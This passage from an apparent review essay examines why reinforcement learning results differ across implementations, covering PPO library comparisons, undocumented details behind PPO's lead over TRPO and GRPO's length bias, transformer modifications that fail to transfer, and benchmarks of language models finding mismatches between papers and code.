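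That second pattern fits a suggestion from the developers of Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL, who pointed to timeouts and value clipping, which limits how far each update may move the value function. A timeout occurs when the time limit stops a game that would otherwise have continued. Suppose an agent earns one point per step and the program discounts each later reward by 1% per step, as PPO's usual Atari setting does. If play continued indefinitely, the discounted rewards would total 100 points. A program that treats the timeout as a real ending records the last step as worth 1 point, while one that estimates what would have followed records 100.

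Baselines treats timeouts as real endings. According to a commenter in hexonfox's thread, Stable Baselines3 corrects this but CleanRL does not. The difference can matter only in games that reach the time limit, and the commenter was unsure how much it affects Atari. Hundal and colleagues report both suggestions as possible causes, without an experiment to confirm them.

### Why two libraries scored so low

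The gap between the strong and weak groups is the study's most striking result and the hardest to interpret. Tianshou and RLlib had both done much better on their own benchmarks. Tianshou's developers reported about 400 points on Breakout, a game in which the player knocks bricks out of a wall, and RLlib's reported 201. In the study, Tianshou averaged 20.4 and RLlib 1.9.

Tianshou's low scores probably come from how the test recorded them. In *Unable to replicate original PPO performance*, rajfly (2024) sent Tianshou's developers the code for what appear to be the same runs, with 56 games and five trials each. Atari training programs usually clip every reward to −1, 0 or 1, and they often treat a lost life as the end of an episode. The posted code does both before logging scores, so it records clipped points per life. The other libraries' large scores look like ordinary points per game.

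Breakout is a good check. Its wall has 108 bricks worth 432 points in total, and the player has five lives. An agent that scores about 400 points has cleared most of the wall, or around 20 bricks per life. If each brick is clipped to one point and each life is scored separately, the recorded score is about 20, close to Tianshou's 20.4.

This would also explain why Tianshou scored about as well as the strong group on some games. It averaged 20.8 on Pong, 33.0 on Freeway and 939.6 on Enduro. All three award one point at a time and have no lives to lose, so clipping does not change the score. Hundal and colleagues attribute Tianshou's successes to the games being easy and having low maximum scores. They also report that Tianshou's developers traced the problem to a misleading code example in their repository, which is compatible with a recording error. One developer had asked rajfly whether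 the reward outputs were consistent across the libraries, and rajfly replied that the same clipping applied to all of them. If Tianshou's scores did go through the clipping, its agents may have played about as well as the others, and the study provides no evidence about the quality of its PPO.

A recording error can't explain RLlib's average score of −19.9 on Pong, where the worst possible score is −21. A post on RLlib's forum, also titled *Unable to replicate original PPO performance*, contains the code for the same test. The code defines its own neural network and applies a reshape command to each stack of four screen images. This command regroups the numbers without changing their order. If RLlib stores the four values of each pixel next to one another, reshaping scrambles the images, and an agent could hardly learn from them.

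But the test code may not be the only problem. In another thread, *PPO results do not match StableBaselines3 results with same settings*, a user reports a similar mismatch in Atari scores with somewhat different settings. Hundal and colleagues did not look for the cause in RLlib's code, since they concentrated on the three strong programs, and RLlib's developers had not responded to their report on PPO.

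The 50% and 15% figures therefore show that a careful team can follow a library's example code and still get results far below what the library can achieve. They don't measure how much PPO itself varies between libraries. Hundal and colleagues acknowledge that a configuration mistake could explain some of the RLlib results.

### DQN, DDPG and the ranking of algorithms

Besides PPO, Hundal and colleagues tested the Deep Q-Network (DQN), which estimates the long-term reward of every action and usually takes the one with the highest estimate. In a pilot study, they trained five implementations of DQN on three Atari games, five times each, with the same hyperparameters. They could not install the original program, so their baseline was the version in Google's Dopamine library, which DQN's developers had recommended as accurate. Most of the other versions had lower final scores or varied much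 more between runs.

Two of the differences between the DQN code in Stable Baselines3 and Dopamine are details that a short description could easily omit. DQN takes the last four screen images as input, but at the start of a game only one exists. Stable Baselines3 repeats that image to fill the gap, while Dopamine uses blank images. DQN also explores by taking random actions, and takes fewer of them as training goes on. Stable Baselines3 starts reducing them immediately, while Dopamine waits until much later. Hundal and colleagues think the second difference could explain why the learning curves rise at different speeds, but they did not swap the schedules to check.

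Their repeat of a published DDPG comparison covered three settings from a 2017 paper by Riashat Islam and colleagues, with Stable Baselines3 in place of the original study's code:

| Setting | Original conclusion | Repeat with Stable Baselines3 |
|---|---|---|
| Network size | 400 and 300 units best | Tied with 100 and 100 |
| Reward scale | No scaling best | No clear winner |
| Batch size | 128 best | 128 best |

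Reward scaling multiplies every reward by a constant before training. Hundal and colleagues count the first two conclusions as overturned. In both cases, the repeat found a tie where the original study had found a clear winner. This is a weaker result than a reversal, and five runs on a single task can easily fail to separate two settings. The original study could also have found a winner by luck. The repeat shows that the advice does not hold reliably across programs, but not whether the cause is DDPG's description, one of the programs or the small number of runs.

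Janssens (2025), in *How Stable are Baselines*, a master's thesis from Leiden University, found that conclusions were more stable across libraries. Janssens compared PPO and two newer algorithms for continuous control, TD3 and SAC, in Stable Baselines3, CleanRL and TorchRL, again with five runs each. Implementations of the same algorithm with the same hyperparameters sometimes performed significantly differently. The ranking of the three algorithms was still mostly the same in every library, but not when each library used its own default settings, as many users would. Janssens tested fewer environments than Hundal and colleagues but examined the code more closely, and found that some of the differences were departures from the published formulas.

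### What counts as the game

Two identical PPO programs can still face different problems. Researchers speak of "Atari" as if the name fully defined the environment, but Castro shows that each part of the mathematical description involves choices that someone has to make in code:

| Part of the mathematical problem | Choices in the Atari benchmark |
|---|---|
| States | How many frames each action lasts (usually 4, originally 5) and how many images the agent sees at once (usually 4) |
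| Actions | All 18 joystick events, or only those that have an effect in the game |
| Starting conditions | A random number of idle moves at the start, up to 30 |
| Rewards | Original points, or points clipped to between −1 and 1 |
| Transitions | Whether a lost life ends the episode, and whether the previous action sometimes repeats at random |

Some of these choices change the information the agent receives. Clipping rewards, for example, gives the agent the same signal for a 1-point reward as for a 1,000-point one. The agent also receives only the last few images of the game, so the usual assumption that the current state contains everything relevant does not hold. Castro trained DQN in Dopamine with different frame settings on five games and found that the settings could greatly affect performance.

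By default, losing a life ends the episode in CleanRL but not in Dopamine. If the episode ends, the program counts all later reward as zero, so the agent learns that losing a life means losing all future reward. If the episode continues, the agent loses only one of its lives. Castro measured the effect with DQN, using five seeds under each setting, but reports it only as learning curves. Someone who compares DQN from Dopamine with PPO from CleanRL at their defaults is therefore comparing two versions of the game as well as two algorithms.

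This setting cannot explain the differences Hundal and colleagues found, because in every library the settings published with their bug reports end the episode when a life is lost. The frame limit is also this kind of choice, and they missed it at first because it was a default of the game library rather than a setting of PPO.

The choice of games can also change the conclusion. Castro compared DQN with Rainbow, a later algorithm that combines several improvements to DQN, on different subsets of the Atari games. Which algorithm did better, and by how much, depended strongly on the subset.

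### How independent were the programs?

The three strong PPO programs are not independent reimplementations. According to *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022), OpenAI published a PPO program in Baselines in 2017, replaced it with a rewritten version the same year and kept revising that until 2020. The developers of Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL then built their programs to match the final revision closely. The CleanRL developers confirm on their documentation page, *Proximal Policy Gradient (PPO)*, that their programs include the same code-level optimizations as Baselines.

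The published Breakout scores reflect this history:

| Program | Breakout score |
|---|---|
| Baselines, as reported in the PPO paper | 275 |
| Baselines, rewritten version, 2018 | 114 |
| Baselines, final revision, 2020 | 409 |
| Stable Baselines3 | 398 |
| CleanRL | about 402 |
| Tianshou | about 400 |
| RLlib | 201 |

The scores come from different experiments, some with only one or two seeds, and RLlib trained for 25 million steps where most of the others used 10 million. Even so, the scores vary more between versions of the original program than between the libraries that copied its final version. Hundal and colleagues measured 407 for Baselines on Breakout, which matches the final revision rather than the paper's 275. Reaching the paper's score would therefore have been a poor test of whether a new program behaves like the one people now use as the standard.

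Agreement between Stable Baselines3, CleanRL and Baselines therefore mostly shows that careful copying works. Copying also preserves mistakes. According to the ICLR Blog Track post, treating timeouts as real episode endings is wrong, but its implementation does so because correcting this would have made the copy less faithful.

Tianshou and RLlib are less closely related to Baselines, but the test made them more similar to it. The Tianshou code that rajfly posted borrows heavily from Baselines for its game set-up, and rajfly changed how the network's final layers are initialized to match Baselines. The shared settings also follow the ICLR Blog Track article. They include an Adam ε of 10⁻⁵, which the PPO paper doesn't mention, so someone working from the paper alone would probably have used their library's much smaller default. Because Hundal and colleagues supplied such details, their results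 could understate how far programs written from the PPO paper alone would differ.

Of these findings, Castro's life-loss setting comes closest to a true specification gap, since the mathematics allows both options, the libraries chose differently and the choice affects scores. The missing ε is a gap in the PPO paper, but every program in the study used the same value, so the study did not measure its effect. The filler images and the exploration schedule in DQN could also be gaps, depending on whether the DQN paper specifies them and whether they caused the differences in score.

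Other results show only that the code differs. The treatment of timeouts is a bug if the aim is to estimate future reward correctly, but an implementation meant to match Baselines would need to copy it. Tianshou's and RLlib's scores most likely reflect how someone set up or recorded the test. The cause of the 2017 TRPO and DDPG gaps is unknown. Henderson and colleagues compared finished programs, so a difference of 1,734 points on HalfCheetah could come from an unclear paper, a mistake in either program or a deliberate improvement. Independent reimplementations could have helped to tell these causes apart, but neither Henderson and colleagues nor Hundal and colleagues had any.

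## Do reported gains come from the published rule or from details outside it?

Researchers who propose a learning rule usually show that their program scores higher than one built on an older rule. The two programs often differ in other ways too, so the higher score may have another cause. Comparing finished programs doesn't show which difference is responsible, so nobody knows what caused the gaps between the TRPO programs. Researchers can test this by adding the new program's other details to the old method, or removing them from the new one, and measuring again. The best-known case is the comparison of PPO with TRPO.

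### What TRPO and PPO change

TRPO and PPO both use the advantage, A, an estimate of how much better an action turned out than the agent expected. They also use the ratio

r = (action's probability under the new policy) / (its probability under the old policy)

Training increases the average of r·A, which makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. The advantages come from data the old policy collected, so they become unreliable if the new policy differs greatly from the old one.

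To prevent this, Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, limited the size of each update:

maximise the average of r·A, subject to average KL(old policy, new policy) ≤ δ

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. If an agent has two actions and its policy moves from 50/50 to 60/40, the divergence is 0.02. A move to 70/30 gives 0.09, which would exceed a limit of 0.07. The trust region is the set of policies within the limit. TRPO's supporting theorem uses a penalty on the largest divergence in any situation, but this would have made the steps very small, so the published algorithm limits the average divergence instead.

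TRPO's constraint is expensive to compute. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, replaced it with a change to the objective:

maximise the average of min(r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A)

With ε = 0.2, the clip function moves any ratio below 0.8 up to 0.8 and any ratio above 1.2 down to 1.2. Suppose the old policy chose an action with probability 0.5:

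| Advantage | New probability | r | r·A | Clipped r times A | PPO uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.55 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| −2 | 0.30 | 0.6 | −1.2 | −1.6 | −1.6 |
| −2 | 0.70 | 1.4 | −2.8 | −2.4 | −2.8 |

For a good action, the objective stops growing when the ratio passes 1.2, so raising the probability further gains nothing. In the last row, a bad action has become more likely, and taking the minimum keeps the full penalty so that training can correct the mistake.

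Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks with three seeds each, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. PPO with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82. Without clipping it averaged −0.39, mainly because it scored very badly on HalfCheetah. PPO also beat TRPO and the other older methods on almost all the tasks. A reader could reasonably attribute these gains to clipping.

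### Nine details in the PPO program

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, compared the PPO program in Baselines with the paper. They found nine steps that appeared only in the code or that the paper treated as side matters:

| Detail | What the program does |
|---|---|
| Value clipping | Limits how far an update moves the value function |
| Reward scaling | Divides rewards by the standard deviation of a running discounted sum |
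| Initialisation | Uses orthogonal starting weights, scaled differently in each layer |
| Learning-rate annealing | Lowers Adam's learning rate during training on some tasks |
| Reward clipping | Limits rewards to a range such as −10 to 10 |
| Observation normalisation | Rescales inputs to mean 0 and variance 1 |
| Observation clipping | Limits the rescaled inputs to a range such as −10 to 10 |
| Activation function | Uses the hyperbolic tangent between layers |
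| Gradient clipping | Limits the combined length of all gradients to 0.5 |

The PPO paper mentions the hyperbolic tangent when it describes the experiments. But it gives a plain squared error for the value function, while the program adds clipping.

Engstrom and colleagues could fully test only the first four details, which can be turned on or off in 16 combinations. For each combination they tried several learning rates, with five seeds per rate, on two simulated walking tasks, Humanoid and Walker2d. They kept the best rate for each combination and compared runs with and without each detail. Reward scaling, initialisation and annealing each had a large effect, and PPO needed all three to reach its highest rewards. They found no evidence that value clipping helped.

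They then crossed the learning rule with the details. Each figure below is the average reward of at least 80 trained agents:

| Learning rule | Details | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Yes | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO | No | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO | Yes | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO | No | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |

The usual comparison is between PPO with details outside the published rule and TRPO without them. In that comparison, PPO leads by 470 points on Hopper. When TRPO has the details too, the lead shrinks to 47 points, which is within the margin of error. On Walker2d, PPO's lead falls from 501 to 242 points, and on Humanoid, a lead of 220 becomes a deficit of 224.

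Averaged over PPO and TRPO, the implementation details add 408 points on Walker2d, 397 on Hopper and 288 on Humanoid. Averaged over runs with and without the details, switching from TRPO to PPO raises the score by 93 points on Walker2d and 73 on Hopper, but lowers it by 68 on Humanoid. The effect of the details depends on the rule, so no single figure gives their share of PPO's lead. On Walker2d, for example, they add 557 points to PPO's score and 259 to TRPO's.

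Engstrom and colleagues concluded that the choice of rule had no significant effect once the details were equal. That is too strong for Humanoid, where TRPO with the details clearly beat PPO. The comparison may also favour TRPO slightly, because they searched for its best combination of details and added a new detail, a divergence limit that changes during training, while PPO used the set from Baselines. All three tasks are robot simulations, so the results may not carry over to Atari.

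PPO without the details is close to what someone might build from the paper's formula alone. It scored 15 to 17% lower than the full program on every task, which gives a rough idea of how much the formula leaves out. Engstrom and colleagues' own description has a similar gap. Their main text gives this version a fixed learning rate, but their appendix mentions searching over "learning rate schedules" for it.

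### Why clipping doesn't keep the policy close

PPO's objective doesn't enforce a trust region by itself. At the start of each round of training, the new policy is identical to the old one, so every probability ratio is 1 and clipping doesn't affect the first gradient step. The length of that step depends on the learning rate and the optimizer. If the step takes the ratio of a good action to 1.6, the clipped objective has zero gradient for that action, so the action's own term does nothing to bring the ratio back to the clipping limit of 1.2.

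Schulman and colleagues pointed out that the clipped and unclipped objectives agree for very small changes to the policy. Programmers use this fact to find bugs. The ICLR Blog Track post recommends checking that all ratios equal 1 on the first batch, since any other value means the program has reconstructed the old probabilities incorrectly.

Engstrom and colleagues measured how much the policies changed on Humanoid. The largest ratios regularly exceeded 1.2, with and without the details. The average divergence stayed within TRPO's limit in both cases, but it rose throughout training without the details, while with them it peaked about halfway and then fell. The details therefore affected the size of the policy changes, which clipping was meant to control.

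Engstrom and colleagues also trained PPO with clipping switched off. This version scored 2,867 on Walker2d, 2,371 on Hopper and 831 on Humanoid, higher than clipped PPO without the details on all three tasks, though the difference on Walker2d could be chance. Schulman and colleagues had reported a much worse result without clipping, −0.39, but they kept the other settings fixed when they removed it. Engstrom and colleagues searched for new settings, and on all three tasks the best learning rate was a fifth or less of the one for ordinary PPO. A smaller learning rate can partly substitute for clipping. The search also covered the details themselves, an advantage that ordinary PPO didn't have.

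### Thirty-seven details

The ICLR Blog Track post lists 37 details in the final Baselines program. Thirteen apply to every task, nine to Atari, nine to robotics, five to networks with a memory layer and one to actions with several parts. The post's programs include all of them and closely match the original's scores.

Some of these details have nothing to do with PPO, but leaving them out can stop it from working. When the pixel values of Atari images were not divided by 255, the first update changed the policy enormously. Another step presses the fire button to start games that require it. According to the post, neither DeepMind nor OpenAI staff knew where this step came from.

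The post collects other people's findings on which details matter but doesn't test this itself. A large study by Andrychowicz and colleagues found that normalising observations helped a lot, value clipping hurt, and normalising the advantages in each batch made little difference. In the same study, PPO's clipped objective beat a plain policy gradient and three other rules on most tasks. So the published rule can matter too, especially compared with one that doesn't limit the size of its updates.

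### Changes to the transformer

The same question arises for the transformer, the network design behind most language models. Researchers have published many modifications to it, usually with evidence that each one helps. Narang, Chung and colleagues rebuilt more than 40 of them in one codebase for *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021). They started from a standard model with 223 million parameters and kept the hyperparameters about the same across versions, along with either the model's size or its amount of computation. They trained each version on web text, adapted it to three language tasks, and also trained it separately to translate English into German.

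Most of the modifications that Narang and colleagues tested brought no meaningful improvement. Those that helped were mostly small changes, such as a different activation function, or changes that made the model larger or slower. Others that helped, such as the Switch Transformer, had been developed in the codebase the team used. The team suspects that gains depend strongly on implementation details, which would explain why methods did better in the code where researchers had developed them.

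Errors in the new code could also explain the result, so Narang and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 modifications to check it. Six replied, and all six confirmed the code was correct. Tuning is a more serious objection. The shared hyperparameters suited the standard model, and a modification that needs a different learning rate would perform worse with them. Narang and colleagues acknowledged that it may be unrealistic to expect modifications to work with fixed settings, and they changed the optimizer for two that clearly needed it. Their study therefore shows that most of the gains disappear in another codebase without new tuning, but it doesn't show that the original results were wrong.

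Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with 19 newer modifications on a model with 1.2 billion parameters. They judged each model by its average score on 12 tests and estimated chance variation from three seeds of the unmodified model. Six modifications improved the score by more than chance would explain, but only two passed a strict correction for multiple comparisons. One of these, HybridNorm, then failed to train at 3 billion parameters with all three seeds.

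The other, Softpick, raised the average score by 0.9 percentage points. Even this gain is uncertain, because three seeds give a poor estimate of random variation. A more cautious test on three seeds of each model gave p = 0.005, which would no longer be significant after the same correction. The failures were much larger than the gains. Replacing one step of the attention mechanism with a sigmoid function lowered the score by 16 points, although the model's loss was only 2.4% higher.

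### GRPO and the length of an answer

Language-model developers adopted PPO to train models on human preferences and ran into the same problem of undocumented details. *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Liu and Von Werra, 2024) examines the code for OpenAI's first such project, from 2019, and identifies important details that people often overlook.

Since then, a variant called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), has become popular for teaching models to reason. PPO needs a second model to estimate the advantage. GRPO has the model answer the same question several times and compares the answers with one another. Leaving out an optional penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point, its objective is

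maximise the average over answers i of (1/Tᵢ) Σₜ min(rᵢₜ·Aᵢ, clip(rᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·Aᵢ), where Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

Rᵢ is the reward for answer i, often 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Tᵢ is the answer's length in tokens (words or pieces of words), and rᵢₜ is PPO's ratio for token t.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* identified two biases in this formula. One comes from dividing by Tᵢ. If two wrong answers of 100 and 1,000 tokens have the same advantage, each token of the longer one receives a tenth of the penalty. Training therefore favours longer answers among wrong answers and shorter answers among correct ones. The other bias comes from dividing by the standard deviation, which is small when nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong. This division multiplies the advantages by 3.0 when one answer in eight is correct and by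 2.0 when four are, so very easy and very hard questions count for more.

The study's alternative, Dr. GRPO, removes the standard deviation and divides by a constant instead of each answer's length. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with Dr. GRPO was about as accurate as one trained with GRPO, and its wrong answers were much shorter. Dividing by length is part of GRPO's published rule but not of PPO's written objective. The five PPO programs that did it anyway included those in TRL, OpenRLHF and verl, three widely used libraries. Their developers may have carried the habit over from pretraining, where every sequence has the same length and the division only rescales the loss.

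Two other groups had reported that PPO training made answers steadily longer, a trend often taken as a sign of emerging reasoning. Their programs also contained the length bias, so part of the growth could have come from the code. The study's own figures suggest that the bias doesn't explain all of it. In DeepSeek's base model, wrong answers to a set of maths questions averaged 1,039 characters and correct ones 621. After reinforcement learning, the averages were 8,206 and 4,965. Both grew about eightfold, whereas the bias should lengthen wrong answers more. But training also turned many wrong answers to hard questions into correct ones, which could hide such a difference.

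The study's headline result is a 7-billion-parameter model that scored 43.3% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. It answered 13 of the 30 questions correctly, against eight for a comparable model, SimpleRL-Zero. The test is small and the two models differed in more than the learning rule, so the result is weak evidence for the new formula.

The untrained model's score depended heavily on the prompt template, the fixed text placed around each question. Its average over five tests was 0.0 with one template, 26.5 with another and 38.2 with none. After training with the second template, the model averaged 51.4. That is a gain of 24.9 points over the untrained model with the same template, but 13.2 points over the untrained model with no template.

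### What libraries mean by GRPO

Later programs called GRPO don't all follow the published formula. According to *PrAg-PO* (2026), TRL, verl and another library, slime, add up the loss over all tokens and divide by the total number of tokens, a method also used in a GRPO variant called DAPO. Suppose a question has two answers, of 100 and 1,000 tokens. The table shows how much each token counts:

| Version | Token in the short answer | Token in the long answer |
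|---|---|---|
| Published GRPO | 0.005 | 0.0005 |
| Division by total tokens | 0.0009 | 0.0009 |
| Dr. GRPO with a constant of 3,000 | 0.00017 | 0.00017 |

Dividing by total tokens removes the length bias within the group, but a token's weight then depends on which other answers the program includes in the total. *Gazal-R1* (2025), which describes a medical reasoning model, acknowledges that its results vary slightly with the size of the local batch, the data its program handles at one time, because the program counts tokens only within that batch.

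Descriptions of Dr. GRPO also differ. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, lists a third change, removing the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. The original study assumed no such penalty for any method it discussed. The survey's formula also omits the constant. The omission matters little with Adam, which mostly cancels the scale of the gradients, but it could matter if the program also clips gradients at a fixed length.

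The formula also leaves open how to handle errors. Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026), in *Rollout Cards*, found that the Verifiers library gives a reward of zero when the reward function crashes, while TRL's GRPO code marks a missing reward as "not a number". Suppose three answers are correct and the grader crashes on a fourth. If the program scores the crash as zero, the model learns to avoid the fourth answer, which may have been correct. If the program leaves that answer out, the other three have equal rewards and the model learns nothing from them. None of the 50 training and evaluation repositories that Masters and colleagues examined reported the number of failed runs next to its scores.

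How much these choices matter depends on the experiment. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) reported that removing the standard deviation raised its scores by 0.06 on average, compared with about 0.67 for the best earlier methods. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on only correct answers with training on only wrong ones, and found the same trends when it repeated the comparison without the length bias. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026), wrong answers became much longer than correct ones under the published GRPO formula, as expected from the bias.

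### Are the details part of the method?

One can object that a method is the whole program and that its inventors are entitled to make it work well. The PPO program was public from 2017, so anyone could see the details, and someone who wants a good agent doesn't care which line of code produces the reward. The table of rewards also leaves out computation. The ICLR Blog Track post argues that PPO's objective is still worth using because it performs about as well as TRPO's and needs much less computation.

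A detail can improve on the published rule. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, give some theoretical support for dividing by total tokens, which differs from the GRPO paper's rule. They also found that clipping matters much more in GRPO than the probability ratio, and that developers can often widen the clipping range far beyond the usual values. So Engstrom and colleagues' finding that PPO can work without clipping on robot tasks may not apply to language models.

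Tuning is also legitimate, as long as researchers tune both methods. A rule may need a different learning rate from its rival, and forcing them to share one can make either look worse. For example, PPO scored −0.39 when researchers removed clipping and left everything else unchanged.

Later documentation can fill gaps in a description. Someone who follows "The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization" will probably get close to the standard PPO program. But that post appeared five years after the PPO paper and describes the 2020 program, not the one that produced the original results. It also can't show how TRPO would have performed in the 2017 comparison if it had used the same details.

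These objections justify using PPO, but they don't show that clipping caused its lead over TRPO. To support a claim about a rule, researchers need to tune both methods equally and give them the same implementation details where possible. Otherwise, "PPO beats TRPO" describes only the two programs compared. For GRPO, researchers also need to name the library and version, and state what the program divides the loss by.

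Researchers can rarely test every combination of details. Nine details that can be on or off give 512 combinations, before any repeats for seeds or learning rates. Testing rival rules in a shared codebase takes less compute, but Narang and colleagues found that it may favour methods developed there. At a minimum, researchers can list the details they used, as the ICLR Blog Track post recommends, and give the older method every one of those details that it can use.

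## What do papers leave out, and can the gaps be found by reading?

Engstrom and colleagues found the nine details in the PPO program by comparing the code with the paper. Nobody does this for most papers, but people who use or rebuild published methods often report the mismatches they run into. Two datasets from 2026 collect such reports to test whether language models can find the same problems by reading.

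### Ninety-two mismatches between papers and code

Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026), in *SCICOQA*, gathered mismatches from GitHub, where researchers publish code and users post questions and complaints, called issues. They downloaded 10,636 issues from 1,890 repositories linked to papers, used a small language model to pick out 232 that seemed to report a mismatch, and checked these by hand. They also drew on 171 reports by people who had each tried to reproduce a single published paper, for a reproducibility challenge or a conference. After further checks, 92 mismatches from 72 papers remained, 42 from issues and 50 from reports.

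| Type | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The code differs from the paper | 51 (55%) | The paper penalises negative values of a quantity, and the code penalises positive ones |
| The paper omits a step in the code | 29 (32%) | The code applies a sigmoid that the paper's formula lacks |
| The code omits a step in the paper | 12 (13%) | The paper trains a classifier on real and generated images, and the code uses only the generated ones |

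The sigmoid example comes from a paper about a network that adapts to the weights of the different terms in its loss. One small network turns those weights into a scale σ and another turns them into a shift μ. An image feature f then becomes

σ · f + μ

The code first passes σ and μ through the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the small networks produce σ = 2 and μ = −1, and the feature is 3. The paper's formula gives 2 × 3 − 1 = 5. In the code, σ becomes 0.88 and μ becomes 0.27, so the result is 2.91. The formula can enlarge a feature, reverse its sign or shift it in either direction, but the code can only shrink it and shift it upwards. Someone who followed the paper would therefore build a more flexible layer than the code's. The dataset doesn't record how much this or any other discrepancy changes the results.

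The boundaries between the types are not sharp. Baumgärtner and Gurevych count the sigmoid as an omission from the paper. But according to one of the dataset's two descriptions of the case, the paper also states that σ and μ come from affine maps, which only scale and shift their inputs. If so, the code contradicts the paper.

About 25% of the mismatches concern the algorithm, meaning its steps and their order, and 24% concern the loss. The rest involve the model's structure, the data, the training procedure or the evaluation. In one evaluation mismatch, the paper defines a model's confidence on a question as the share of its sampled answers that are correct, while the code takes the maximum. If one answer in ten is correct, confidence is 0.1 by the paper's definition and 1 in the code.

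The dataset's definition of a mismatch excludes ordinary bugs, default settings that a user can change to match the paper, and standard engineering steps, such as adding a small number to a denominator for stability. Some of these excluded details can change an algorithm's behaviour. For example, the position of Adam's ε matters when gradients are very small.

### Searching the paper and the code together

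Baumgärtner and Gurevych gave 22 language models the text of each paper and its code and asked for a list of mismatches between the two. Another model judged whether any item on the list matched the known mismatch, and its verdicts agreed well with human ones. The best two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, each found 43 of the 92 known mismatches (46.7%).

Both models found 59.5% of the mismatches from GitHub issues but only 36% of those from reproducibility reports. Half of the cases from the reports are omissions from the paper, which are the hardest type to find. A model can search the code for a step that the paper describes, but to find an omitted step it has to pick out a few lines among thousands, most of which no paper would describe.

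The models may do worse on papers that were not in their training data. When the eight best models received the code without the paper, they still found 20.8% of the real mismatches on average, compared with 39.9% when they received both. Some repositories summarise the paper, which would help, but the models may also have memorised papers during training. Most of the best models did worst on the newest papers, which fits memorisation.

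The mismatches the models reported were usually real. For 20 papers, Baumgärtner and Gurevych checked the reported mismatches that were not among the known cases, and 86% of GPT-5's and 94% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's were correct. A list of mismatches from such a model is therefore worth reading, but an empty list is weak evidence that the code matches the paper.

*Dude* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) improved on this by searching in both directions. The system extracts claims from the paper and looks for each one in the code, then extracts notable steps from the code and looks for each one in the paper. Both searches can raise false alarms. A sentence in a paper often allows several implementations, and an agent may expect one and report the others as mismatches. To prevent this, a second agent rereads the paper and makes the claim more precise before the system searches the code again. For the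 search from code to paper, a filter removes steps that don't matter to the paper's contribution.

With GPT-5.4, Dude found 74 of the 92 mismatches (80.4%), while the same model working alone found 54 (58.7%). Each produced about five invalid reports. A simpler team of agents that searched in both directions without these safeguards found 69, with about 24 invalid reports. Across four language models, Dude's gain over a single model was largest for omissions from the paper, averaging 28.5 percentage points.

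Some of this gain could come from Dude's agents finding the known mismatches online, because they can search the web for work that a paper cites, and the issues and reports behind the 92 cases are public. This is less likely in a test on 20 papers from two recent conferences, because those mismatches were not already in a dataset. In that test, Dude found 45 valid mismatches and the single model found 29, and each made three invalid reports.

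### Reading the description alone

People who rebuild a method independently have no code to compare with the paper, so they have to notice gaps in the text. Ma and colleagues built their benchmark to test this skill, using 660 method descriptions that each have one known defect that makes them unready to implement. In 163 of them, the defect is real and comes from a GitHub issue or a reproducibility report that also supplied the answer. In the other 497, a language model created the defect by altering one detail of a complete description.

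The benchmark sorts defects into ambiguity, incompleteness and inconsistency, which here means a conflict between two sources. Incompleteness is the most common class.

One paper compares an ordinary layer with a mixture-of-experts layer, which contains several small networks, called experts, and uses only some of them for each token. The ordinary layer has as many parameters as the other layer's "activated parameters", but the paper does not define that phrase. Suppose each expert has a million parameters, and the mixture-of-experts layer always uses one shared expert and selects two of eight others. The ordinary layer would have two million parameters if only the selected experts count, three million if the shared expert also counts, and nine million if all the experts count. The intended number was three million. An implementer who chose nine million would make the ordinary layer three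 times the intended size and could reach a different conclusion about which design is better.

An incomplete description can look complete. One description of a neural network for graphs explains how to compute a score for each neighbour of a node and turn the scores into weights with the softmax function, but omits a step in between, LeakyReLU, which multiplies negative scores by 0.2. For two neighbours with scores of 1 and −1, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12 without this step, and 0.77 and 0.23 with it. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best model in the study, rated this description ready to implement.

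In one case where a paper and its code disagree, the formula multiplies the log-probability of each training example by that example's own weight, while the code multiplies every log-probability by every weight. With weights of 2 and 0 and log-probabilities of −1 and −3, the formula gives 2 × (−1) + 0 × (−3) = −2. The code adds all four products and gets −8, which is the sum of the weights times the sum of the log-probabilities. The individual weights no longer matter, so the method just learns to imitate its data. A reader who has only the paper can't discover this kind of conflict.

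### How the benchmark scores a reader

Ma and colleagues tested 13 models on three tasks, the first of which was to decide whether a description is ready to implement. On real cases, GPT-5.6 Sol accepted 31% of the defective descriptions and rejected 34% of the repaired ones. Its average accuracy across the two groups was 67.5%, compared with 91.0% for human researchers on a smaller sample.

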